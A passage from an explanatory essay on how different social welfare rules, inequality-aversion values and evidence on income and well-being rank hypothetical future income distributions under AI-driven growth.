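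The ranking of actual countries also changes with ε. Gaspar and colleagues calculated equivalent incomes for 139 countries from household surveys, adjusting for price differences. In 2015, average income per person was $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. The United States was still ahead at ε = 0.5, with an equivalent income of $20,880 against $17,470, but Sweden led at ε = 1.5, with $15,478 against $14,404. At ε = 2, the United Kingdom had also overtaken the United States, whose equivalent income had fallen to $7,985. About half of the 139 countries ranked at least two places lower at ε = 2 than they did by average income.

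The Swedish case fits the usual picture of inequality aversion, in which the richer country ranks first at low values of ε and the more equal one at high values. The comparison between A and B differs because the lowest incomes are higher in the more unequal society, as in the optimistic AI forecasts. Creedy looked for a simple way to predict when the ranking by measured inequality reverses and concluded that there isn't one. He recommends trying a wide range of values of ε. An analyst who tried only 0, 1 and 2 on these scenarios would miss the second switch.

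### Why Scenario C always ranks above Scenario A

Scenario C has a higher equivalent income than A in every row of the first table, and at any ε in between, because each of its five incomes is higher than the corresponding income in A. Atkinson's function gives every extra dollar a positive value, so raising an income can never lower the total. At ε = 4, the richest fifth's extra $715,000 still raises C's total, but by almost nothing.

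For the same reason, C ranks above B, since four groups have more and the richest fifth has the same. B ranks above today's distribution because nobody has less and three groups have more. Among the four distributions, only the ranking of A and B depends on ε.

People who think C is worse than A therefore can't express that view by choosing a higher ε. Creedy notes that some people might reject the Pareto principle, for example because they object to a gain that goes only to the richest person. Everyone gains in the move from A to C, so this objection doesn't apply, although a more general objection to wide gaps might.

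### Testing all inequality-averse functions at once

Atkinson's formula is one way to favor the worse-off, and a ranking that holds for every ε might still fail under another formula. In 1983, Anthony Shorrocks found a test that covers all such formulas. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005) explains how to carry it out.

To draw a generalized Lorenz curve, the analyst lines people up from poorest to richest, adds up their incomes one by one, and divides each running total by the size of the whole population. The results are then plotted against the share of people counted so far. An ordinary Lorenz curve plots shares of total income instead, so it doesn't show how rich the society is. If one society's generalized curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, and higher somewhere, the first society has higher social welfare under every function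 that values extra income and favors transfers from richer to poorer people.

The test works because we can always turn the society with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve by raising some incomes, moving money from richer people to poorer people without reversing their positions, or both. All functions of this type count both changes as improvements.

The table takes one person from each fifth and shows the running totals in thousands of dollars. Dividing the totals by five would give the heights of the curves but would not change the comparison.

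| People counted | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Poorest two-fifths | 90 | 80 | 110 |
| Poorest three-fifths | 180 | 140 | 210 |
| Poorest four-fifths | 315 | 230 | 360 |
| Everyone | 600 | 1,230 | 1,360 |

C's total is higher than A's in every row, so no inequality-averse function of this type ranks A above C. B's total is higher than A's in the first and last rows but lower in the three between, so the curves cross twice, and which of the two ranks higher depends on the function.

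Bellù and Liberati explain in a companion guide that someone who cares only about average income looks at the end point of the curve, and someone who cares only about the poorest looks at the start. They add that a curve that starts and ends higher than another, but isn't higher throughout, must cross it at least twice. In this example, people with either of these extreme views prefer B, and only people with views in between can prefer A.

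Ordinary Lorenz curves can't replace generalized ones here. In one of Bellù and Liberati's examples, five people have incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If only the middle income rises, to 11, the ordinary curves cross and can't be used to rank the two distributions, even though nobody is worse off. If only the highest income falls, to 13, the ordinary curve shows a more equal society, although the only effect is to make one person poorer. With the generalized curve, the first change counts as an improvement and the second as a loss.

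When the curves cross, some inequality-averse functions rank the scenarios differently, but Atkinson's may all give the same ranking. If every income in Scenario A were an eighth lower, its curve would still cross B's, but B would have the higher equivalent income at every value of ε. The generalized Lorenz test is a good first step because nobody needs to agree on ε if the curves don't cross. If they do cross, the analyst still has to calculate the rankings.

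### Other rules on the same incomes

Amartya Sen proposed a simpler index in 1976, which multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. It gives $73,200 for Scenario A, $88,000 for Scenario B and $112,000 for Scenario C, so it ranks B above A.

Sen's index favors B because its weights depend on people's position in the ranking and not on how much they have. With five equal groups, the index works out as a weighted sum of the incomes, from poorest to richest:

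(9 × first + 7 × second + 5 × third + 3 × fourth + 1 × fifth) ÷ 25

A dollar for the poorest fifth counts nine times as much as a dollar for the richest fifth, whether the richest have $100,000 or $100 million. The richest fifth's extra $715,000 therefore outweighs all the other changes combined. Under Atkinson's function, by contrast, another dollar for the richest counts for less and less as they get richer.

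In the data Gaspar and colleagues used, Sen's index and Atkinson's function rank countries most similarly when ε is 1.5. At that value, Atkinson's function ranks A above B, with an equivalent income of about $79,000 for A and $73,000 for B. Two rules that rank existing countries in largely the same way can thus rank future scenarios differently when top incomes are far higher than any in today's data.

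The rules also differ in whether one person's weight depends on what other people have. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) describes a family of principles under which the ranking of a change that affects only some people doesn't depend on how well off the others are. Atkinson's function has the same property when applied to incomes. Incomes of $60,000 and $90,000 appear in both A and B, so they cancel out, and the ranking depends only on $30,000, $135,000 and $285,000 in A and $35,000, $45,000 and $1 million in B. Under Sen's index they don't cancel, because someone with $60,000 is in the second fifth in A, with a weight of 7, and in the middle fifth in B, with a weight of 5.

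Leximin is maximin with a tiebreaker. It ranks scenarios by the income of the poorest group and, if those incomes are equal, by the income of the second-poorest group, then the third, and so on. In the invented example, it ranks C first, B second and A third, because their lowest incomes are $40,000, $35,000 and $30,000. If B's lowest income were also $30,000, maximin would rank A and B equally, but leximin would rank A higher because its second-poorest fifth has $60,000, compared with $45,000 in B.

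Leximin ignores the size of gains and losses. It would still rank B above A if B's lowest income were only one dollar higher than A's, even though 60 percent of people have much less in B. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, criticizes leximin for disregarding total well-being and utilitarianism for disregarding its distribution.

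A sufficiency rule gives priority to people who don't have enough. Sakamoto's version ranks outcomes first by the total well-being of people below a threshold, and uses everyone's total well-being only to break ties. A simple way to apply the idea to income is to count each person's income only up to the threshold. Income above the threshold then can't make up for someone else's shortfall.

| Rule, in thousands of dollars | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | A or B? |
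|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen's index | 73.2 | 88.0 | 112.0 | B |
| Lowest income (maximin and leximin) | 30 | 35 | 40 | B |
| Average income, counted up to $40,000 | 38 | 39 | 40 | B |
| Average income, counted up to $60,000 | 54 | 52 | 56 | A |

With the line at $40,000, only the poorest fifth falls short in either A or B, and the shortfall is smaller in B. With the line at $60,000, the second fifth in B also falls short, by $15,000 a person, which is more than the $5,000 a person that the poorest fifth gains in B. The ranking changes when the line passes $50,000. An advocate of sufficiency therefore can't choose between A and B without saying how much is enough, and moving the line by a few thousand dollars could change the choice.

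B would rank above A again if the line were above $370,000, because B's total is much larger. Hardly anyone would call that a threshold for having enough, but the pattern is the same as with Atkinson's function, with B ahead at both extremes and A ahead in the middle. The patterns match because an inequality-averse function that adds up a separate value for each income is mathematically a blend of threshold rules with different lines. Raising ε shifts most of the weight from high lines to low ones.

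Scenario C ranks above A in every row of this table too. The choice of rule matters for judging B but not C, because only B leaves the middle groups worse off than they would be in the slower future.

### The same growth, shared or concentrated

The first two scenarios of Dynan and colleagues are much easier to rank. Both have the same 16 percent of extra growth, which everyone shares in the first scenario and the top fifth keeps entirely in the second. Dynan and colleagues describe the second as the first "plus a shift of income upward."

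Atkinson showed that, for distributions with the same total, comparing ordinary Lorenz curves gives the same ranking as unanimous agreement among inequality-averse functions (explained in Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990). Shorrocks later extended the result to distributions with different totals.

Applying the two patterns of growth to the invented incomes for Today gives these results, in thousands of dollars. The last two columns are equivalent incomes.

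| | Poorest fifth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Richest fifth | ε = 0 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra growth | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 190 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Growth shared in proportion | 23.2 | 46.4 | 69.6 | 104.4 | 220.4 | 92.8 | 53.7 |
| Growth only at the top | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 254 | 92.8 | 46.9 |

The Pareto principle can't rank the two kinds of growth, because the richest fifth is better off when it keeps all the gains. The running totals of income, starting from the poorest group, are higher under shared growth until the last group, where they are equal. Shared growth therefore ranks higher at any ε above 0, and the two rank equally at ε = 0. The size of the difference depends on ε. At ε = 2, shared growth raises the equivalent income by about $7,400, while growth that goes only to the top raises it by less than $600.

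The calculation assumes that households have the same total income after taxes in both scenarios. In the forecast by Dynan and colleagues, the government collects somewhat more tax when the gains go to the top, because people with high incomes pay higher average rates. After thirty years, federal debt as a share of GDP is 49 percentage points below the official projection in that scenario, compared with 39 points below it when everyone shares the gains. The extra revenue raises the lowest incomes only if the government spends it on people with low incomes.

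## What value the inequality-aversion parameter should take

Scenario B ranks above Scenario A when ε is below about 1.16 or above about 3.58, and A ranks higher in between. Looking up a published estimate of ε doesn't settle the ranking, because some estimates concern income and others well-being, and the wording of a survey question can change the answer severalfold.

### Converting aversion over well-being into aversion over income

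The most common mistake is to use an estimate of one parameter as if it were the other. Before an estimate of α can stand in for ε, the analyst has to put back the falling usefulness of money. Let η (eta) be the speed at which extra money loses its usefulness, and suppose that a person's well-being depends on income y as follows:

well-being = y^(1−η)

If society then applies Atkinson's formula to well-being, it adds up well-being^(1−α) ÷ (1−α). Substituting the first expression into the second turns each person's term into y^((1−η)(1−α)), apart from a constant factor. This is Atkinson's function for income, with 1−ε equal to (1−η)(1−α), so:

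ε = η + α(1−η)

If η is 0.5 and α is 0.48, then ε is 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.74. A dollar for someone with $40,000 counts about 5.5 times as much as a dollar for someone with $400,000. An analyst who used 0.48 as ε would get a ratio of only 3.

The formula works only if η is below 1. If η is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and ε varies from person to person. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point to life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale. With α at 0.48, ε is then about 1.05 for someone whose life satisfaction is 7 and about 1.09 for someone at 4. The moral weight adds little to ε here because income has only a small effect on life satisfaction.

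### What people say when asked directly

The value of 0.48 comes from *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), for which Layard and Oparina surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how other people in the country had answered. They then judged how important it was to help someone move up one point from different starting points. Layard and Oparina fixed the importance of moving from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked for a number between 0 and 100 for each higher step.

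| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The median respondent therefore valued the step from 9 to 10 about half as much as the step from 2 to 3. Fitting Atkinson's formula to the seven freely chosen answers gives an α of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction. These weights can change which policy ranks higher. A policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 scores 100,000, while one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9 scores 75,000, although the second adds more life satisfaction in total.

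Many respondents struggled with the task, and about 21 percent said the questions made no sense to them. This group tended to give every step the same importance, so their answers imply an α of −0.10. Among people who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. Layard and Oparina therefore suspect that 0.48 understates the public's aversion to inequality. That is plausible, but a utilitarian who understood the task would also value every step equally, and might find the questions odd.

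If η is 0.5, correcting for confusion wouldn't change the ranking of A and B. An α of 0.61 gives an ε of about 0.8, and α would have to reach about 1.3 before A ranked higher. A more serious worry is that respondents rated importance without having to give anything up. Someone who rates one step at 100 and another at 50 may not be willing to give up two of the second to get one of the first.

### Estimates from gambles

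In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 UK adults to make choices involving five imaginary lives. These ranged from someone with a job they love, close family and excellent fitness to someone who is lonely, physically unable to work and often short of money. Respondents typically rated the lives at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for satisfaction.

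In one set of questions, respondents imagined making a medical decision for themselves. They could accept one of the lives for certain or take a gamble that might bring a better or worse one. In another set, they acted as policymakers, choosing between the same life for everyone and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

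Each gamble started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time a respondent refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and eventually 1 in a million. Someone who refuses at 1 in 5 but accepts at 1 in 10 is probably indifferent at a risk of around 14 percent. At that risk, the gain is about six times as likely as the loss, so the loss must matter about six times as much to them.

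The median inequality-aversion parameter was six in the policy choices between neighboring lives and about two in the medical ones. Excluding gambles that involved death, 87 percent of people were averse to inequality, and 73 percent were more averse to it than to risk in their own lives. Aversion to inequality was not significantly related to political views.

These answers imply large sacrifices for equality. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but half of respondents would rather have everyone at 5.69 than keep the existing distribution.

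To compare the two surveys, Layard and Oparina set the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in their survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the data from Cooper and colleagues, depending on how one combines the answers. An Atkinson function gives values that low if α is between roughly 1.8 and 3.5. If η is 0.5, ε is between about 1.4 and 2.25, and A ranks above B. Two surveys of British adults, only four months apart, therefore support opposite rankings.

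Part of the difference may come from the way people handle small probabilities. Many people treat a 1 in 1,000 risk as if it were much larger, which makes them look more averse to bad outcomes than they are. When Cooper and colleagues adjusted for this, the largest sacrifice for equality fell from 1.76 points of life satisfaction to 0.74. They had to extrapolate for risks below 1 percent, because nobody had measured the effect there. The odds offered were also far apart, so someone who would accept a risk of at most 1 in 12 had to refuse 1 in 10 and was next offered 1 in 100.

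### Estimates based on income

Surveys about income show a similar split, and they estimate ε directly, so their results need no conversion. According to Layard and Oparina, studies usually find an ε between 0.1 and 0.5 when people are asked whether they approve of taking money from someone richer and giving part of it to someone poorer. Estimates run from 1 to over 3 when people choose between a society with a higher average income and one with less inequality.

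The table shows how far apart these values are. For each value, it gives the share of the money that could be lost in a transfer from one person to another with half the income before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.

| ε | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |

The low estimates are also hard to reconcile with an α of 0.48. If α is 0.48 and ε is 0.5, η has to be about 0.04, which would mean that an extra dollar is nearly as useful to a millionaire as to someone who can't pay the rent, and few people believe that. More likely, answers to the transfer question reflect something besides views about inequality.

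When a transfer takes money from a richer person, respondents may feel that the person earned it, distrust whoever carries out the transfer, or dislike waste for its own sake. Any of these would lower the estimate of ε without showing that the respondent is content with inequality. A choice between two societies doesn't involve taking money from anyone.

The choice between societies has a different problem, because people often imagine living in them. Clark and D'Ambrosio review survey and experimental findings and distinguish a disinterested judgment of inequality from a self-interested one, in which people care how their own income compares with others'. Respondents who don't know which income they would get may also choose the more equal society just to avoid the risk of being poor.

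Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, tried to separate inequality aversion from risk aversion by asking people to choose between lotteries and between imagined societies. Median risk aversion, which economists often treat as a measure of social inequality aversion, was between 2 and 3. Most people were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society, apart from any wish to avoid risk.

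Choosing between A and B is more like choosing between societies than making a transfer, which is a reason to give the higher estimates more weight. The transfer studies are more relevant to the later question of whether people living in Scenario B would vote to tax the richest fifth.

### The values governments use

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising policies, weights an income group's gains by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. An extra £1,000 then counts as about £2,460 for a group with half the national median income and about £410 for a group with twice the median. Officials who use these weights must also present the unweighted figures.

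The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate of how quickly money loses its usefulness, so 1.3 is a value of η. The guide uses it as ε, which amounts to setting α at zero. A prioritarian who accepted the Treasury's evidence would need a higher ε.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a different value, 1.0, for comparisons between people living at different times. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for both purposes in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, which is free to reject their advice. They accept that the two parameters are different in principle and defend the common value as a simplification.

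The US briefly had a similar policy. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income using an ε of 1.4. The revision began to apply to new proposals in March 2024, but the office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version calls for a description of who gains and who loses but sets no weights, so the totals count every dollar equally, as if ε were 0.

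All the weights above 1 rank A over B, but not by much, and the ranking depends on how rich the richest become. If the richest fifth in Scenario B had $2 million each, the lower switching point would rise to about 1.35. The British values of 1.25 and 1.3 would then rank B over A, but the former American value of 1.4 would still rank A first.

### Estimates inferred from tax systems

Another approach works backward from existing taxes. One version assumes that governments set income tax so that everyone who pays it gives up the same amount of well-being. If money loses its usefulness at a constant rate η, then:

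η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate)

A tax schedule that takes 20 percent of someone's income, and 30 percent of their last pound, would imply a value of about 1.6. Freeman and Groom report estimates of about 1.5 for the current UK tax schedule and 1.57 for 1949 to 2010.

These results depend on the assumption of equal sacrifice. Under a flat tax, everyone's marginal rate equals their average rate, so the formula gives exactly 1, even if the politicians who introduced the tax didn't care about inequality. Freeman and Groom add that actual tax schedules reflect revenue needs, the risk of discouraging work, tax avoidance and political bargaining. They treat the tax estimates as a benchmark rather than a clean measure of moral views.

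Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2024), in *The Welfare of Nations*, drop the assumption of equal sacrifice. They use a model of the economy to work out how much weight a government would have to give each person's well-being for existing taxes and public debt to be its best choice. In France between 1995 and 2007, people with low incomes had the greatest weight. In the US over the same period, they had the smallest weight and the richest had the greatest. Replacing the American weights with the French ones in the model reduces the US Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.78 to 0.63.

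A weight that rises with income gives priority to the better off, which amounts to a negative α. Hardly anyone would defend that as a moral view. Le Grand and colleagues don't claim that Americans hold it, because their weights reflect the whole political process, including voting rules, bargaining and lobbying. Such weights are therefore a poor guide for judging a future in which AI has made a small group much richer. If that group used its money to get its taxes cut, we would infer from the method that society had become less concerned about inequality.

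The table sets the main estimates against the two switching points.

| Evidence | ε | A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance since February 2025 (no weights) | 0 | B |
| Survey questions about transfers of income | 0.1 to 0.5 | B |
| Layard and Oparina, if η = 0.5 | 0.74 | B |
| Survey choices between societies | 1 to over 3 | A, except near 1 |
| UK Green Book | 1.3 | A |
| Cooper and colleagues, if η = 0.5 | about 1.4 to 2.25 | A |
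| UK taxes, assuming equal sacrifice | about 1.5 | A |

The estimates fall on both sides of the lower switching point, 1.16, and hardly any come close to the upper one, 3.58, so the lower one matters far more for anyone relying on this evidence.

### Groups choosing behind a veil of ignorance

People may not think about distribution in a way that any value of ε can capture. In experiments that began in the 1980s and are described in their book *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested which distribution rule people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The philosopher John Rawls, who called this condition a "veil of ignorance", thought people would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible.

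Frohlich and Oppenheimer divided students into groups of five and taught them four rules: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each group had to discuss the rules and agree on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them accordingly, so a bad choice could cost them money.

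Most groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) repeated the experiment in Poland, and the guaranteed floor was again the most popular choice. The options offered may partly explain the result, since groups can easily agree on a compromise between two simpler rules.

This rule can never favor Scenario A over B. If the group sets the floor at $30,000 or less, both scenarios satisfy it and B has the higher average. If the floor is between $30,000 and $35,000, only B satisfies it. Above $35,000, neither does. The rule ignores the middle groups' losses in B. A limit on the gap could favor A, but few groups wanted one.

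### Whether aversion should change as everyone gets richer

Under Atkinson's function, multiplying every income by the same number never changes a ranking. That is harmless when converting dollars to yen, but it is a substantial moral claim if everyone actually becomes ten times richer.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) gives an example with two people. Someone might prefer that both have $50,000 than that one has $95,000 and the other $25,000, because the poorer person would be close to poverty. If all the incomes were doubled, the same person might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each, because nobody would be poor and the total would be larger. No constant ε allows both judgments. If ε is above about 0.9, the equal distribution ranks higher in both cases, and if ε is lower, the unequal one does.

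On this view, aversion to inequality should fall as a society gets richer. Someone might apply an ε of 2 at the incomes in Scenarios A and B, and an ε of 1 if all those incomes were ten times higher. They would choose A in the first case and B in the second.

Some people hold the opposite view. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster they may give priority to those most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues take this as a model for society, in which inequality is acceptable when survival depends on it but harder to justify when resources are abundant. A person who thinks this way would become more averse to inequality as AI made everyone richer.

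A third objection concerns absolute income gaps. After the strikes of May 1968, French employers agreed to raise all pay by 13 percent, which left relative inequality unchanged. As Echenique and colleagues recount, radical students felt cheated because an executive's raise was ten times as large as a laborer's. They would presumably have objected to Scenario A, which also raises every income by the same percentage.

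Simply choosing a different ε for each society can produce absurd results. Suppose an analyst thinks that richer societies should be more averse to inequality, and applies an ε of 1 to Scenario A and 2 to Scenario C. The equivalent income is then $91,000 for A and $87,800 for C, so A ranks higher even though all five groups have higher incomes in C.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring consistency. In a simple version of their approach, a society's welfare is a blend of its average and its lowest level:

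welfare = (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × lowest

The weight ρ depends on welfare, so the analyst has to find a level of welfare that gives the same ρ used to calculate it. Welfare calculated this way always rises if everyone becomes better off. Applied to incomes in the two-person example, this formula allows both judgments if ρ is above about 0.29 in the poorer society and below that in the richer one.

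This construction shows that changing aversion can be consistent, but not which way it should change. Someone has reason to let aversion fall with growth if they think the danger of inequality lies in poverty, but not if they object to the gap itself or to the power it brings.

### Whether public opinion should decide

Layard and Oparina call the degree of inequality aversion an ethical question without a scientific answer, but argue that governments should still know what the public thinks. Governments can't avoid choosing a value, because adding up life satisfaction without weights sets α at zero, which the median respondent in Layard and Oparina's survey rejects. Since officials have to impose some value on everyone, there is a democratic case for using the one people support. Cooper and colleagues similarly caution against analysts who claim to know voters' true preferences better than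 the voters do.

Using surveys to set the parameter has practical problems. The form of the question can move the estimate from 0.3 to 3, so whoever writes the survey can greatly influence the result. People's own circumstances also affect their answers. In Layard and Oparina's survey, α was 0.57 among people who rated their lives at 3 or 4, but only 0.14 among those who rated them at 10. And a survey of British adults leaves out most of the people AI would affect, including those in poor countries and those not yet born.

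The deeper objection is that a majority can be wrong about morality. If most people thought a minority's suffering counted for less, a survey would record that view accurately but wouldn't justify it. Freeman and Groom give weight to experts, partly because the public may find it hard to judge what a parameter implies. In the surveys they cite, the values economists recommended averaged about 1.35, with a median of 1, and the median among philosophers was 1.25. But experts can be wrong about morality too, so their agreement doesn't prove that a value is right either.

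The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is a strong case for using public opinion to set the weights an elected government uses, because the government acts on the public's behalf. The case for using it to decide whether Scenario B is really better than Scenario A is much weaker. To decide that, people have to examine their own judgments, and they can use the leaky bucket to ask how large a loss they would accept when moving money to a person with half the income. Someone whose limit is 55 percent or less should prefer B. Someone whose limit is between 55 and about 92 percent should prefer A, and someone with a higher limit should prefer B.

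## How much well-being extra income brings when people are already rich

Someone who weights everyone's well-being equally can set ε equal to η, which measures how quickly extra money loses its usefulness. They would then rank Scenario B above Scenario A if η is below about 1.16. Life-satisfaction surveys provide evidence about η that doesn't depend on tax schedules or people's views about inequality. Most of this evidence suggests that η is about 1, which puts B slightly ahead, but very little of it covers people as rich as B's richest fifth.

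### Equal percentages, equal gains

In most surveys, a given percentage rise in income goes with about the same rise in life satisfaction, whatever the starting income. As a formula:

life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

If well-being follows this pattern, η is 1, and going from $20,000 to $40,000 brings as much as going from $500,000 to $1 million.

*Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) estimates the slope b from the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). Across 155 countries, b was 0.33 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely answers vary within a country. Doubling average income therefore goes with a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is about two points on the ladder, that is close to half a point, the figure used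 in the calculations below. *The New Stylized Facts about Income and Subjective Well-Being* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2012) found almost the same slope, 0.34, both between countries and between richer and poorer people within a country.

In Scenario C, the poorest fifth's income rises from $20,000 to $40,000 and the richest fifth's from $190,000 to $1 million. If each doubling of income adds half a point of life satisfaction, the poorest gain 0.5 points and the richest gain 1.2. Each extra dollar raises life satisfaction about 17 times as much for the poorest, but the richest gain more in total because they receive 40 times as many extra dollars.

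Concentrated growth is inefficient at raising life satisfaction. Average income in B is more than twice as high as in A, but average life satisfaction is less than 0.05 points higher. If everyone's income in A rose by the same percentage until the average matched B's, average life satisfaction would rise by about half a point.

These calculations assume that the whole slope is an effect of income. If part of it has other causes, all the gains would be smaller. For example, healthy or cheerful people may find it easier to earn money.

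### Whether the gains stop at some income

Stevenson and Wolfers found a slope of 0.67 among countries with a GDP per person above $15,000 and 0.25 among those below. They also compared people within 98 countries, and in 61 of them the slope was steeper above a household income of $15,000 than below it. These results contradict what many researchers used to think, which was that extra income stops mattering once people have met their basic needs, at a threshold somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 per person. In that case, the slope would be close to zero among rich countries.

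There is much less evidence about people with very high incomes. In a 2007 Gallup poll of 1,014 Americans, 60 percent of people with household incomes between $100,000 and $150,000 said they were very happy, as did 83 percent of those between $250,000 and $500,000 and everyone above $500,000. But the two highest income groups contained only 15 and 8 people.

Life satisfaction is a judgment about one's life as a whole, and day-to-day feelings might follow a different pattern. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton used yes-or-no questions about the previous day and reported that daily happiness in the US stopped rising at an annual income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) instead used over a million reports of how Americans felt when asked, on a continuous scale.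 Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

The two sides then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found a plateau only among the least happy 20 percent of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, happiness in this group rises with income up to $100,000 and then levels off. For people in the middle it rises steadily, and for the happiest it rises faster above $100,000. The 2010 study may have found a plateau because its yes-or-no questions were good at picking out unhappy people but not at distinguishing happy people from very happy ones.

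A plateau could change the ranking of A and B. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income up to some level and then stops rising. A ranks above B if that level is between about $52,500 and $733,000. If it is higher, B ranks above A, but that assumes the richest fifth keep benefiting from extra income beyond about $733,000 a person, where there is hardly any evidence.

### What unlimited income could be worth

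If η is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so the total gain has no limit. If η is above 1, there is a limit to how much well-being income can bring. When η is 2, well-being is −1/y, where y is income in thousands of dollars. Raising a person's income from $50,000 to $100,000 then adds 1/50 − 1/100 = 1/100. Any further increase, however large, adds less than another 1/100, because 1/y shrinks toward zero.

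The table shows the value of larger and larger incomes, counting the gain from $50,000 to $100,000 as 1.

| Income rises from $100,000 to | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $1 million | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| $10 million | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.3 | 1.0 |

The middle column uses the UK Treasury's value for η, 1.3. The difference between 1 and 1.3 looks small at ordinary incomes, but it determines whether there is a limit to the well-being that extra income can bring. In the invented scenarios, moving from Today to C gives the richest fifth 2.4 times as much extra well-being per person as the poorest fifth if η is 1, about the same amount if η is 1.3, and a sixth as much if η is 2.

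Choosing among these columns for an AI boom requires extrapolating beyond the data. Stevenson and Wolfers plot countries with GDP per person from about $250 to roughly $64,000, and average income in B is almost four times the top of that range. Stevenson cautions that the absence of a plateau so far doesn't mean there will never be one.

The ladder also can't measure very large gains. If people with an average score of 7 gained half a point each time their incomes doubled, they would reach the top score of 10 after six doublings, when their incomes were 64 times as high. Their scores couldn't rise after that, even if their lives kept improving.

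### Meaning, purpose and the loss of work

Other aspects of a good life have a weaker connection to income. Stevenson uses survey answers from 132 countries, in which people in poor countries are more likely to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning, although they are much less satisfied with their lives. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analyzed these answers and found that the difference in purpose or meaning disappears after adjusting for how religious people are. Average income also has little connection with whether people felt proud of something they did the day before, or did something interesting.

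Within Japan, richer people report more *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living. But this relationship is much weaker than the one between income and life satisfaction, and volunteering and community involvement matter far more. Stevenson concludes that income alone does little for meaning, but doesn't claim that it does harm. Pursuing income could still do harm if it left people with less time for friends, worship or volunteering.

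AI could raise people's incomes and also take away their work. For someone in the poorest fifth, moving from Today to Scenario C doubles their income, which adds about half a point of life satisfaction. If losing their job lowered their satisfaction by more than that, through isolation or loss of purpose, they would end up less satisfied despite the higher income.

The size of the loss would depend on the job and on what replaces it. Stevenson cites research finding that low-income workers feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire, whereas professionals often get much of theirs from work. She also compares AI with 20th-century household appliances. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first raised standards instead of freeing time, and in 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Many women felt that housework had become pointless, until education and paid jobs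 gave them other roles. The comparison gives some reason for optimism, but those women could move into paid work, and people who lose their jobs to AI might not have that option.

### Whether growth makes societies happier

The evidence on income and life satisfaction so far compares people or countries at one point in time, but AI would change incomes over time. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin argued that economic growth doesn't raise average happiness. The Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but countries that grow faster over the long run don't become happier faster.

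*The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020) compared countries' long-run trends in happiness with their economic growth rates. It found no statistically significant relationship in a set of 54 countries with records averaging 28 years, or in another set of 96 countries with records averaging 14 years. By its estimates, raising a country's annual growth rate by one percentage point would take 1,000 years to increase happiness by one point in the first set and 500 years in the second.

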